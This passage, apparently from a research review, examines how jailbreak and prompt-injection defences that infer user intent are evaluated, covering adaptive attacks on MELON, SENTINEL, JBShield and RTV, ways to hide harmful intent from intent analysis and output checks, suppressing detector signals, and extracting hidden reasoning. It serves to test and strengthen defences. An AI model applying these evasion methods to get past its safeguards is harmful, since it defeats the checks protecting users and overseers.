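Let I be the event that the analysis of intent doesn't stop the answer. Let H be the event that the answer is harmful and serves the original goal, and C the event that any output check lets it through. For one try per goal:

ASR = P(I and H and C) = P(I) × P(H given I) × P(C given I and H)

The first two conditions often conflict. Suppose an attacker gets past the analysis on 30% of tries, and 60% of those tries produce a harmful answer. With no output check, the ASR is 18%. The attacker then disguises the request more heavily, and 90% of tries get past the analysis. But the answering model now often fails to understand the request too, so only 10% of those tries produce a harmful answer. The attacker gets past the analysis three times as often, yet the ASR has halved to 9%.

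Something similar happened in two of the tests described above. Tong and colleagues found that many prompts passed both of their checks but produced harmless replies. Chen and colleagues' attack on SENTINEL tended to produce gibberish when it successfully hid the request.

Testing each stage separately doesn't show how often an attack would beat both. If 60% of prompts get past the analysis and 50% produce a harmful answer from the undefended model, the share that does both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and an attacker will look for prompts that do both.

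The exact conditions depend on the design:

| Design | Analysis of intent | Answer | Output check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention Analysis and Intent-FT | The stated intention must not lead the model to refuse | Harmful | None |
| Bidirectional Intention Inference | The intention inferred from the request must look acceptable | Harmful | The intention inferred from the reply must look acceptable |
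| SENTINEL | No stated intention | Harmful | The score must stay below the threshold at every check |
| Prompt–response verification | The Task Analyst must not persuade the Judge to block | Harmful | The Judge must allow the reply |

An attack strictly needs an innocent-looking intention only when the defence blocks requests whose intention looks harmful. With Intention Analysis, a model can label the intention harmful and still answer, so a search that discarded every prompt labelled harmful would miss attacks that work.

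### Why the defence belongs inside the search

The simplest way to meet all the conditions is to send every candidate prompt through the complete defended system and score the output. A common shortcut is to search against the undefended model and then replay the successful prompts on the defended system. Such a search selects only for harmful answers, so it does not favour prompts that would also get past the analysis, and it stops as soon as the undefended model complies.

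An experiment at OpenAI gives an idea of how much the shortcut can miss. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied whether reasoning models become harder to attack when they spend more computation thinking before they answer. Forty people attacked the model o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 working prompts for each level. The researchers then sent each level the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

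At the highest level, only 19% of these transferred prompts worked. But the people who attacked that level directly still found their 20 prompts, after an average of 22.6 attempts each. The five levels were settings of a single model, so prompts may transfer even less well from an undefended model to one with an added defence.

A search also needs to measure partial progress on every condition. The defence Data Sentinel, for example, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word, so an attack has to change the target model's task and still pass that check. Nasr and colleagues scored each candidate attack on how likely the target model was to produce the attacker's text and how likely the checking model was to repeat the secret word, giving the second score 1.5 times the weight. Their attack passed the check every time.

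Adding the scores worked there, but it can mislead a search. Suppose a tester rates each prompt from 1 to 10 on each of the three conditions. A prompt that scores 10 for an innocent intention, 1 for a harmful answer and 10 for the output check gets a total of 21. A prompt that scores 6 on all three gets 18, although it is probably much closer to success. Ranking by the lowest score would reverse their order. Whatever score guides the search, a try should count as a success in the ASR only if it meets all three conditions.

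### What the evaluator has to declare

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies what the attacker knew about the defence, whether the attacker saw the intention the defence inferred, what the attacker received after a failed attempt, and how many attempts were allowed.

Nasr and colleagues directly measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker against MELON, a prompt injection defence. MELON runs an AI agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a fixed request to summarise the material the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON flags the material as containing hidden instructions, because the actions don't depend on the user's request. An attacker therefore needs text that makes the agent follow the hidden instructions in the first run but not the second.

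On Llama-3.3-70B defended by MELON, a fixed attack template succeeded in 23% of scenarios. A search by an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76%, because it happened to find text that worked only in the first run. An attacker with full knowledge of the paper and the code could deliberately search for text that met both conditions. This search quickly found a way to do so, and the success rate rose to 95%.

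On this model, searching added 53 percentage points to the attack's success rate, and knowing the defence added another 19. With that knowledge, the attack succeeded on about four fifths of the scenarios where the uninformed search had failed. The 19-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone, though luck in the search may account for part of it.

The 19 points shouldn't be carried over to other defences. Generic searches already beat Intention Analysis on about 90% of goals on Qwen, so knowing the defence could add little there. On Llama they succeeded on only 17% to 32% of goals, which leaves an informed attacker much more room to improve.

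An attacker who can see the intention the model inferred can tell why an attempt failed. If the model inferred the intention correctly, the attacker needs a better disguise. If the model got it wrong and still refused, something else caused the refusal. Intention Analysis normally hides the inferred intention from users, while Intent-FT shows it unless the interface removes it.

A tester can use the hidden intention to guide a search even if real attackers would never see it. A prompt found this way still exposes a real weakness, because anyone can send it. But the tester can't use the number of queries in that search to estimate how much effort an outsider would need. An evaluator who wants that estimate should run a second search that uses only what an ordinary user can see.

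The evidence is mixed on how much feedback helps an attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attacker both the verdicts and the confidence scores of the detectors it faced. They argue that searching with only a pass-or-fail result for each try is little better than random guessing. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment, however, hiding the replies from the attacker made little difference, perhaps because it had only ten tries in which to learn from them. Feedback probably matters more in long searches, and against defences that reject nearly everything at first.

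An evaluator should specify how many retries the attacker gets, whether the model's replies vary between tries, and whether the defence keeps a record of earlier failures. Prompt–response verification keeps no long-term memory across sessions, so an attacker who starts a new session after each refusal faces the same defence. If a company closes accounts after repeated refusals, the evaluator should measure that protection separately from the defence.

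### Does longer reasoning help?

Many newer models reason at length before answering, and a defence that reads intent adds more reasoning, which could make a model harder to fool. Zaremba and colleagues found strong support for this on tasks with a clear right answer. In one, they gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems along with text from an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer. As the models used more computation to reason, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero.

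Whether more thinking protected the models against harmful requests depended on the attack. The researchers first combined 60 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with 35 existing jailbreaks. More thinking made the models substantially safer, even when the score counted only the worst tenth of replies to each request. The researchers then had another language model write its own attacks on requests from the same benchmark, with feedback and up to 25 tries per request. There was little evidence that more thinking helped against these attacks, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few tries at every level of thinking. A developer who tested only the existing jailbreaks would have concluded that longer reasoning protects against misuse.

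Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to a mismatch between the judge and the model's own policy. Early on, the attacker removed any sign of bad intent, which left a request for information with legitimate uses. The model could answer this request without breaking its policy, but the judge compared the reply with the original harmful goal and counted it as a successful attack. This is a serious difficulty for defences that read intent, because reasoning cannot reliably recover an intention that the prompt no longer shows.

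Thinking for longer made o1-preview harder to attack but didn't prevent attacks. Attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per working prompt at the lowest level of thinking and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels were all close to 16, so the increase wasn't steady, and the averages are rough because each level had only 20 prompts.

Attackers can also try to cut the reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues tested a prompt meant to make the models think less, and found o1-preview much more resistant to it than o1-mini. A tester should therefore record both the reasoning level requested and how long the model actually reasoned on each try. A defender can track reasoning length too, and flag unusually short reasoning.

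### Should the attacker see the reasoning?

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on SORRY-Bench, a fixed set of harmful requests, and varied the length of the models' reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When they judged only the final answers, length made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every length. When they judged the reasoning instead, robustness fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer.

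They explain the fall with a simple calculation. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token in a text of L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

which rises towards 1 as L grows. The result therefore follows partly from the measure, since adding text can never remove harmful content that is already there. But it is still a practical problem. A model may work out dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, and a user who can read the reasoning gets the details anyway.

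This experiment doesn't show whether visible reasoning helps an attacker write better prompts, because nobody in it used the reasoning to revise an attack. Measuring that would take two searches with the same budget, one with the reasoning visible and one without. For Intention Analysis, an evaluator should judge the first reply for harmful content whenever users can see it, and separately test whether an attacker who reads it succeeds more often.

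Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which people tried to extract the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini. They succeeded at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Whether extra reasoning helps may also depend on the underlying model. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied models that accept images, which an attacker can exploit by making tiny changes to an image's pixels. They added a safety instruction to the prompt and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is further from producing the attacker's chosen text. For a model with extensive training on attacked images, the instruction raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. For a model with no such training, the instruction gave no protection and the attack succeeded.

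Their explanation is that a model can only benefit from a safety instruction if it can still follow instructions while under attack. In their main test of longer reasoning, a 20-billion-parameter model gained little from reasoning longer until they trained its image-processing component to resist attacks. The explanation would also fit the finding that Intention Analysis protects Llama much better than Qwen. The comparison is speculative, because altered pixels are very different from persuasive text, but it is a good reason to test an intent-reading defence on more than one model.

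### The Guardrail Advisor: a search without the defence

Two studies from 2026 set out to test defences that read intent against stronger attackers. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an attack and a defence from an analysis of 35,000 jailbreak attempts. Their defence, the Guardrail Advisor, is a small fine-tuned model that strips away role-play, encoding and other disguises and states the underlying request in plain words. Other safety mechanisms can then act on that statement. Their attack, the Jailbreaking Enhancer, rewrites failed prompts to strengthen features that the analysis linked to harmful answers.

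On Pan and colleagues' own data, the Enhancer raised the attack success rate on an undefended Qwen model from 23.66% to 28.01%. Adding the Advisor cut the enhanced attacks' success rate to 5.00%. On StrongREJECT, the Advisor cut it from 12.82% to 0.13%. The researchers present this as a contest in which attacker and defender evolve simultaneously.

However, the attacker doesn't seem to have adapted its prompts to the Advisor. The Enhancer keeps rewriting a prompt until a classifier predicts that it will cause a jailbreak, and that classifier was trained on attacks against models without the Advisor. The procedure as described doesn't feed the Advisor's output back to the Enhancer. The results without the Advisor also exactly match an earlier test of the Enhancer (12.00% before enhancement and 18.69% after it on the TwinBreak benchmark), which suggests that the researchers reused that test's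 prompts when they tested the Advisor.

The Enhancer also searched for prompts that met only one of the conditions, making an undefended model comply. It did not select against prompts whose real request was easy to extract. Pan and colleagues had chosen harmful requests that models typically refuse when asked directly, so an Advisor that states the request plainly should stop most of these attacks. An informed attacker would look for prompts that the Advisor misstates but the target model still answers harmfully.

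It is also unclear how often the Advisor stated the request correctly. Its statements scored an average of 21.67 out of 100 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference statements that people had prepared. Good paraphrases can score low, so the statements may still have been correct. But if the target model received a garbled request and gave a harmless reply, the test would count that as a success for the defence.

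The 0.13% success rate must be an average over many attempts per request, because it corresponds to about one success in 770 attempts and the small version of StrongREJECT that Pan and colleagues used has only 60 requests. The share of requests for which at least one attempt worked could be higher, and that share matters more for an attacker who can retry.

### Prompt–response verification: knowledge without feedback

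Thota and colleagues took almost the opposite approach. Their attacker knows that the defence has a Task Analyst, a Safety Analyst and a Judge, but doesn't know their exact instructions or see any of their messages. GPT-5-Mini rewrote harmful prompts from 18 benchmark datasets to make their purpose sound legitimate, producing 8,413 prompts. In a second version, it also added justifications meant to sway the Judge.

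A separate model checked that each rewrite kept the harmful aim of the original and added no new operational details. Two people audited 1,000 of the rewrites, and the checking model agreed with their final labels on 91.7%. This check guards against a common cause of a low ASR, which is rewriting that makes a harmful request harmless.

| Defence | Original prompts, ASR (%) | Rewritten to hide intent | Also aimed at the Judge |
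| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent that reasons step by step | 12.8 | 21.9 | 24.1 |
| Full verification | 4.1 | 7.3 | 8.9 |

Full verification did much better than the single agent in every column. Thota and colleagues add that it degrades less under attack. In percentage points it does, since hiding the intent raised its ASR by 3.2 points, compared with 9.1 for the single agent. But both ASRs rose by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.8, so in relative terms the attack weakened the two defences about equally.

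The rewriter received the original prompt, the type of threat and an instruction, and it wrote one version. It tried again only if that version failed the check on its aim, and it never learned whether the defence had blocked a rewrite. The attack therefore used knowledge of the defence but did not adapt to its responses. That knowledge was also limited, because it only shaped the researchers' instruction, and the rewriter never received a description of the defence to reason about.

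Ten independent tries, each with a 7.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once 53% of the time. Even if some goals are harder than others, an attack that searches could therefore have a much higher attack success rate (ASR) than one that tries only once.

The results for separate parts of the defence show that this attack, too, worked mainly on one condition. It rewrote requests to look innocent but included nothing to make the replies look less harmful. This misled the Task Analyst, which reads intent, more than the Safety Analyst, which looks for harm in the reply. The Task Analyst alone let through 28.6% of the rewritten attacks, and the Safety Analyst alone 16.4%.

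A simple rule that blocked the reply if either analyst objected let through 9.6%. If the two analysts made independent mistakes on the same set of harmful replies, they would both miss only 4.7%. The difference could arise because the same prompts tend to mislead both analysts, or because the target model gave a harmful reply to only about half of the prompts. In the second case, even independent mistakes would produce a figure close to 9.6%. Thota and colleagues don't report how often the target model complied, so we can't tell which explanation is right or how much of the low ASR is due to the defence.

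A rule that blocked a reply only if both analysts flagged it let through 24.1%, less than the 28.6% for the Task Analyst alone. This is impossible if both figures came from the same verdicts, because the rule can never block more than either analyst does alone. The verdicts must have differed between runs, so small differences between the variants mean little.

The comparison offers some evidence that dividing the analysis between agents helps more than having one agent reason at greater length, at least against prompts that weren't adapted to either design. Asking the single agent to reason step by step lowered its ASR on the rewritten attacks only from 24.6% to 21.9%. Splitting the work between separate agents lowered it to 11.2% with one round of discussion and 7.3% with two.

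| Test | Did the attacker know the defence? | Did the defended system give feedback? | Type | ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MELON, first search (Nasr and colleagues) | No | Yes | Iterative | 76 |
| MELON, second search (Nasr and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Informed and iterative | 95 |
| Guardrail Advisor (Pan and colleagues) | No | No, only a separate classifier did | Iterative, but not against the defence | 5.00 and 0.13 |
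| Prompt–response verification (Thota and colleagues) | Its general structure | No | Informed | 7.3 and 8.9 |

These tests used different tasks and models, and the last two defences faced weaker tests than MELON did, so the table doesn't show that they are stronger than MELON.

A stronger test of prompt–response verification would not have to use more model calls. Each try takes six calls, including the reply itself, so checking 8,413 prompts once takes about 50,000 calls, while a search with 45 tries on each of 100 goals would take at most 27,000. The attacking model could receive a full description of the defence and see either the delivered reply or a refusal, as a real user would. The tester could keep the analysts' hidden messages to find out which condition stopped each failed attempt.

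## How can a sound defence be told from a weak attack?

An attack success rate (ASR) of 5% may mean that the defence stopped the attack on the other 95% of goals, or that the attack was too weak to find the prompts that work. Researchers who attack image classifiers ran into this problem years before anyone tested a jailbreak defence, and most methods for dealing with it come from their work.

### Lessons from image classifiers

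An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that had been accepted at a leading machine learning conference and were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model.

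Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Some put a step with no usable gradient in front of the classifier, some added randomness, and some used such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adversarial examples still existed, but the gradient no longer led to them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. For four of them, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

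Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples generated during training, held up much better. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims. The developers had also run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting obfuscated gradients.

In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a long checklist of common evaluation mistakes in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation, because a useless defence could pass them all and some of the strongest defences don't. Weak evaluations persisted. Nasr and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 2020 by Tramèr and others, in which variants of simple, known attacks broke defences from top conferences.

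### Four checks that carry over

Learning how a defence works can't make an attacker's best attack worse, because the attacker can ignore the information and run the old attack. If a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, the white-box attack needs improving, and Carlini and colleagues suggest looking at the individual cases that only the black-box attack solved. The attacks on MELON pass this check, since the attacker who knew the defence did better.

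If a goal counts as beaten once any try succeeds, a larger attack budget should never lower the attack success rate (ASR). Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps. If the ASR rises, the search had not finished, and the lower figure partly reflects where the tester stopped. An unchanged ASR is less conclusive, because a search can improve late, as the attack on Data Sentinel did.

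**An attack with no limits should succeed every time.** Image attacks normally limit how much each pixel may change. Without that limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an attack that still fails is faulty. This check needs changing for jailbreaks, because most attackers can already write whatever they like. A tester can instead let the attacker control part of the defence, for example by writing the stated intention that Intention Analysis passes to its second call. Even then, the attack may not succeed every time, because the model may not know the answer to a harmful question. A better ceiling is the share of harmful requests that the same model can fulfil once its safety training is removed.

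**The attack must beat the undefended model.** If it can't, we can't learn anything about the defence from its failure against the defended model. The tester should run exactly the same attack in both cases, including any terms added to get around the defence. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing only the protective parts of a defence. For Intention Analysis, that could mean keeping both calls but replacing the analysis and safety wording with neutral text. If the attack fails there too, the two-call format may simply be disrupting the search.

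A related check compares the attack with random guessing. For images, random changes shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. For jailbreaks, the baseline could be the same number of prompts written without feedback. The search that Bayoumi and colleagues ran did nearly as well without access to the replies, so it gained little from feedback.

Each of these checks can expose a weak attack, but passing all of them does not show that an attack is strong, because it may still miss a class of prompts that would work.

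### Planting a success for the attack to find

A more direct way to test an attack is to run it against a defence that definitely has a weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues built such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They compare it to a unit test in programming, which checks one piece of code on a case with a known answer.

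An image classifier normally has a large part that turns the image into features and a small final layer that turns the features into a label. The test keeps the large part and replaces the final layer. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Generate many slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the limit on changes and some exactly at the limit.
2. Train a new final layer to tell the two groups apart, and skip the image if the layer can't do this perfectly.
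3. Run the original attack, starting from the unaltered image, and record whether it finds an allowed change that switches the label.

Every copy of an image changed up to the limit switches the label, so a successful change always exists. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to find one for at least 95% of images. They also try roughly as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be useful.

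The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. In one case, the attack found a planted success only 4% of the time because a bug let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted success and cut the real defence's accuracy under attack from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. The detector may rarely flag anything on the new task, and an attack could then pass a single test while ignoring the detector. In the regular version, the planted successes are images that the detector does not flag. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions. One published attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on them because it ignored the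 detector. Its replacement scored 0.99 and cut the defence's accuracy under attack from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the test is necessary but doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the researchers had used a working attack with the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random changes found more than 75% of the planted successes, so the test was too easy. Four of the improved attacks broke their defences but still failed the test. An attack needs to pass the test only if it fails to break the defence, since anyone can check the result of a successful attack.

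A version for jailbreak defences would need several things:

- A planted success for every goal. A tester could fine-tune the answering model, or loosen the analysis of intent, so that a certain broad style of prompt gets through.
- A harmless target. The model could protect a code word, so that the test produces nothing dangerous.
- Partial progress. If only one exact password worked, no search could find it, and failure would mean nothing. Prompts closer to the planted style should get measurably closer to success.
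- A baseline that uses the same number of prompts with no feedback, to show how hard the test is.
- An inverted version, in which the system releases the code word only if the analysis labels the intention harmful. An attack that always hides its intention, whatever the analysis does, would fail.

The main difficulty is keeping the altered system similar enough to the real one. Replacing the last layer of an image classifier leaves most of it intact, while fine-tuning a language model can change its behaviour in many ways. A tester also can't use the test score to correct an ASR. If an attack finds 60% of planted successes and beats the real defence on 6% of goals, a perfect attack would not necessarily reach 10%, because the planted successes may be easier or harder to find than the real ones.

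Carlini and colleagues also recommend running a new attack on a defence that others have already broken, which is less demanding. PAIR beat Intention Analysis on 89% of goals with Qwen-2.5-7B. A new attack that succeeds on only 30% against the same defence and model, with the same goals, judge and budget, is too weak to support claims about another defence.

### SENTINEL's adaptive test

The white-box test of SENTINEL, the defence that looks for intent by matching the prompt to the reply, is a good case for these checks. Chen and colleagues modified three attacks to disrupt the matching and ran two versions of each on Vicuna-7B. One version only pushed the model to begin with a compliant phrase, while the other also pushed it to name the harmful request in that opening. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs), with the number of successes in brackets, assuming 300 cases per attack.

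| Attack | Plain, no defence | Plain, with SENTINEL | Adaptive, compliant opening | Adaptive, opening names the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 81.67% (245) | 6.00% (18) | 3.00% (9) | 4.33% (13) |
| AutoDAN | 84.67% (254) | 2.67% (8) | 6.67% (20) | 5.33% (16) |
| GPT-Fuzz | 39.67% (119) | 4.33% (13) | 3.67% (11) | 4.67% (14) |
| PAIR | 67.33% (202) | 7.33% (22) | not run | not run |

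GCG did worse after the attacker gained full knowledge of the defence, which shouldn't happen but could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues used 300 cases per attack in the main test. They don't give the number for the adaptive test, but all six of its attack success rates match whole numbers of successes out of 300, and samples of 100, 150 or 200 couldn't produce all six. If both tests used 300 cases, the gap between 6.00% and 3.00% has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, so chance could just barely explain it. Chance could easily explain the gap between 6.00% and 4.33%.

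Results for individual goals would be more informative, assuming both attacks used the same 300 goals. If all 9 adaptive successes were on goals where plain GCG also succeeded, the adaptive attack failed on 9 goals where plain GCG succeeded and gained no new ones, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different goals, the probability would be about 12%.

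Whatever the explanation, a white-box attacker could have used PAIR, which needs no access to the model's weights. The ASR for such an attacker is therefore at least 7.33%, regardless of how the adaptive versions scored. It is probably higher, because an attacker can try several attacks on the same goal. Chen and colleagues ran seven plain attacks on Vicuna-7B with SENTINEL in place, with 92 successes in total. If the seven used the same goals, an attacker who tried them all would succeed on between 7.3% of goals (if the successes overlapped completely) and 30.7% (if they never overlapped). Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure.

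AutoDAN's successes rose from 8 to 20 with one adaptive version and to 16 with the other. Over the three attacks together, though, knowledge of the defence made almost no difference. The plain versions succeeded 39 times in 900 cases, and the two sets of adaptive versions succeeded 40 and 43 times.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between hiding the request and getting a useful reply. When the attack kept the reply on topic, the matching step found the request almost perfectly. Their explanation is plausible and would explain why the adaptive attacks gained so little. It doesn't explain why GCG would do worse, because an attacker who sees that hiding the request ruins the reply can stop hiding it.

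The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. It was designed to disrupt the matching, but SENTINEL stops a reply when its harm score gets too high, and the attack's objective did not include lowering that score. The formula for the attacker's copy of the matching step also omits α, the setting that controls how much SENTINEL favours a broad selection. This amounts to setting α to 1 instead of 0.25, which would make the copy reward spread that the real defence penalises. The omission may just be shorthand. Chen and colleagues also report no results for the adaptive attacks with SENTINEL switched off, so a reader can't tell how many of the failures came from the defence and how many from useless replies.

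One further experiment could largely settle the question by adding the harm score to the attack's objective and varying the weight given to evading the defence, starting from zero. Each setting would run with SENTINEL on and off. At zero weight, the ASR should be at least as high as plain GCG's, about 82% without the defence and 6% with it. If it is lower, the attack is faulty. If the ASR with SENTINEL stays near 6% at every weight, and the replies without SENTINEL become useless as the weight increases, the conflict that Chen and colleagues describe is probably real. If some intermediate weight gives a much higher ASR, their original attack was too weak.

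### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Other researchers have tested JBShield with a stronger attack than its developers used. JBShield reads two signals from a model's hidden states, one for harmful content and one for the style of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B against a version of GCG adapted to the defence. *Revisiting JBShield*, from May 2026, points out that they didn't describe that attack's objective in detail and that no code for it was public.

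The re-evaluation didn't succeed immediately either. The researchers tried several objectives, each on 100 harmful goals with up to 600 steps per goal. They calculated the ASR as a share of the prompts the search produced, so the last column shows it as a share of all goals instead.

| What the attack tried to suppress | Prompts produced | Reported ASR (%) | Successes per 100 goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
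| The model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1 | 6 |
| The jailbreak signal | 100 | 0.0 | 0 |
| The harmful-content signal | 94 | 50.0 | 47 |
| Refusal and the harmful-content signal | 88 | 53.4 | 47 |

A tester who stopped after either of the attacks in the first two rows would have concluded that JBShield was almost unbreakable. Suppressing the jailbreak signal fooled the detector every time but never produced a harmful answer. The final attack needed about 40 steps on average, so the original 0% can't have meant that the defence took a lot of effort to break. The paper presents this attack as an improvement, but the conversion shows that it beat no more goals than the one before it. When the researchers recalibrated JBShield with different amounts of data and attacked it again, they beat between 38 and 59 goals.

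They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the hidden states line up with the refusal direction at the last five tokens in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. RTV flags any prompt whose numbers differ from those of both harmless requests and openly harmful ones, and leaves the model to refuse the openly harmful ones. RTV caught all 164 of the prompts from the attack on JBShield. A new white-box attack designed against RTV reached an ASR of 7% and took an average of 514.5 steps per goal, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

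This looks much better than JBShield's result, but the same checks raise doubts about it. RTV detected only 58% of ordinary PAIR prompts. The model could still refuse the other 42%, but if it gave harmful answers to more than one in six of them, PAIR would exceed the 7% success rate of an attack with full knowledge of the defence. Judging the replies to those prompts would be an easy way to find out.

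The 600-step limit is also a problem, because most searches used most of those steps. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. In RTV's favour, the successful searches took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that the remaining goals were harder and that doubling the limit might add few successes.

The most serious doubt concerns the attack's objective. The attack searches for prompts that minimise a loss. One term in the loss should draw the prompt towards the harmless group, but the paper prints this term as a constant divided by the squared distance to that group. This term shrinks as the distance grows, so minimising it would push the prompt away from the harmless group and make it easier to detect. The researchers tried five weights for the term on 20 goals, and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term was hurting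 the attack.

The sign may be wrong only in the write-up, because the paper has another inconsistent sign. It defines the refusal direction as harmful minus harmless, which should give harmful prompts the higher values, but its plots show the reverse. The code, which the researchers promise to release after review, should show which version they ran. A planted-success test would also have caught the problem, since an attack that moves away from its target would miss nearly all the planted successes. Until someone checks, the 7% is weak evidence that RTV is robust.

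### What a failed attack can establish

One working attack refutes a claim of robustness, but no experiment can give the defender proof that every possible attack fails. As Nasr and colleagues write, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack shows only that a particular search, with a particular budget and amount of knowledge, did not beat a particular model on a sample of goals. Testing more goals makes the ASR for that search more precise but gives no information about untried searches.

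How much a failure should raise confidence depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defence had a weakness. Let s be the probability, before the test, that the defence is sound, and w the probability that the attack would expose a defence that isn't. If a sound defence always survives, then after a failed attack

P(sound) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − w))

Suppose a defence has a 20% chance of being sound before it is attacked, close to the two in nine image defences that Athalye and colleagues didn't break. If the attack had a 30% chance of breaking an unsound defence, its failure raises the probability that the defence is sound only to 26%. If it had a 95% chance, the probability rises to 83%. Nobody knows exactly how likely an attack is to break an unsound defence, but planted successes and known-broken defences give a rough idea. Without such evidence, a reader has little reason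 to assume that the likelihood is high.

Running more attacks helps only if they are likely to fail for different reasons. With w at 30%, two independent attacks would raise the probability to 34%. SENTINEL's three adaptive attacks all used the same term to disrupt the matching step, so a flaw in that term would have weakened all three. Human attackers are useful because they tend to find different weaknesses from those an automated search finds, as the competition run by Nasr and colleagues showed.

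Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a mathematical theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing out a mistake in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. They argue that critics of a defence should likewise be able to reject its evaluation by showing that the attack was too weak, without having to break the defence themselves. This seems right to me as a standard for claims, though

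 a developer who has to protect a product today may still reasonably prefer a poorly tested defence to none.

The people who run these attacks usually built the defence themselves, which gives them a conflict of interest even if they are honest. A strong attack may undermine their main result, and reviewers can't easily tell whether a low ASR comes from a sound defence or a weak attack. After months of work on a defence, it is also natural to take a failed attack as confirmation that the defence works and stop testing. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to change their mindset at this point and try as hard as they can to break what they have built.

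*Revisiting JBShield* shows that researchers can put more effort into attacking somebody else's defence than their own. The researchers tried three families of attack on the other defence in 16 settings, before any recalibration. Against their own, RTV, they ran two attacks on the full set of goals, after some tuning on a small pilot sample. They deserve credit for giving the attacker full knowledge of RTV and for reporting that the attacks sometimes succeeded. But a rival with the same skills would probably have kept trying after reaching a 7% success rate.

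Developers still have to test their own defences, and Nasr and colleagues note that they are often best placed to find the weaknesses. They recommend that developers spend time attacking a new defence by hand and make it easy for outsiders to do the same. Working code saves outsiders a lot of time. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that broke the 2018 image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Developers can also publish the attacks that failed, with their objectives, settings and results for each goal, so that outsiders can check those attacks for mistakes before building new ones.

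## Can a test say what the right answer is when the same words may come from an honest or a malicious user?

Every attack success rate so far depends on a list of goals that somebody has labelled harmful. A request to build a bomb is easy to label. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) includes a harder case: "What documents are needed to verify someone's identity?" A notary might ask this before a signing, and an impersonator might ask it before stealing an identity. If both send exactly these words, a defence that infers intent from the message can't tell them apart, and any single guess about their purpose will be wrong for one of them.

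More careful reasoning doesn't help, because the text lacks the information needed to distinguish the two users. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) writes a request's harmfulness as H = h(T, I, C), where T is its text, I is the user's intent, and C is the context, including the user's role, authorisation and target. A detector that works on the request receives only T. Yin and colleagues proved something similar about DoubtProbe's structured summaries. If two requests produce the same summary, nothing computed from it can reliably tell them apart. Likewise, if an honest and a malicious user send the same message, nothing computed from the message alone can reliably reveal which is which.

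### A limit on every detector

Most honest and malicious prompts differ, so the amount of overlap between the two groups matters. Let B be the distribution of prompts from honest users and M the distribution from malicious users. The total variation distance d between B and M is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. If d is 0.10, one could pair honest prompts with malicious ones so that 90% of the pairs matched word for word.

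Let f(x) be the probability that a detector flags prompt x. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious prompts it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest ones. Then

TPR − FPR = Σ f(x) [M(x) − B(x)], summed over all prompts

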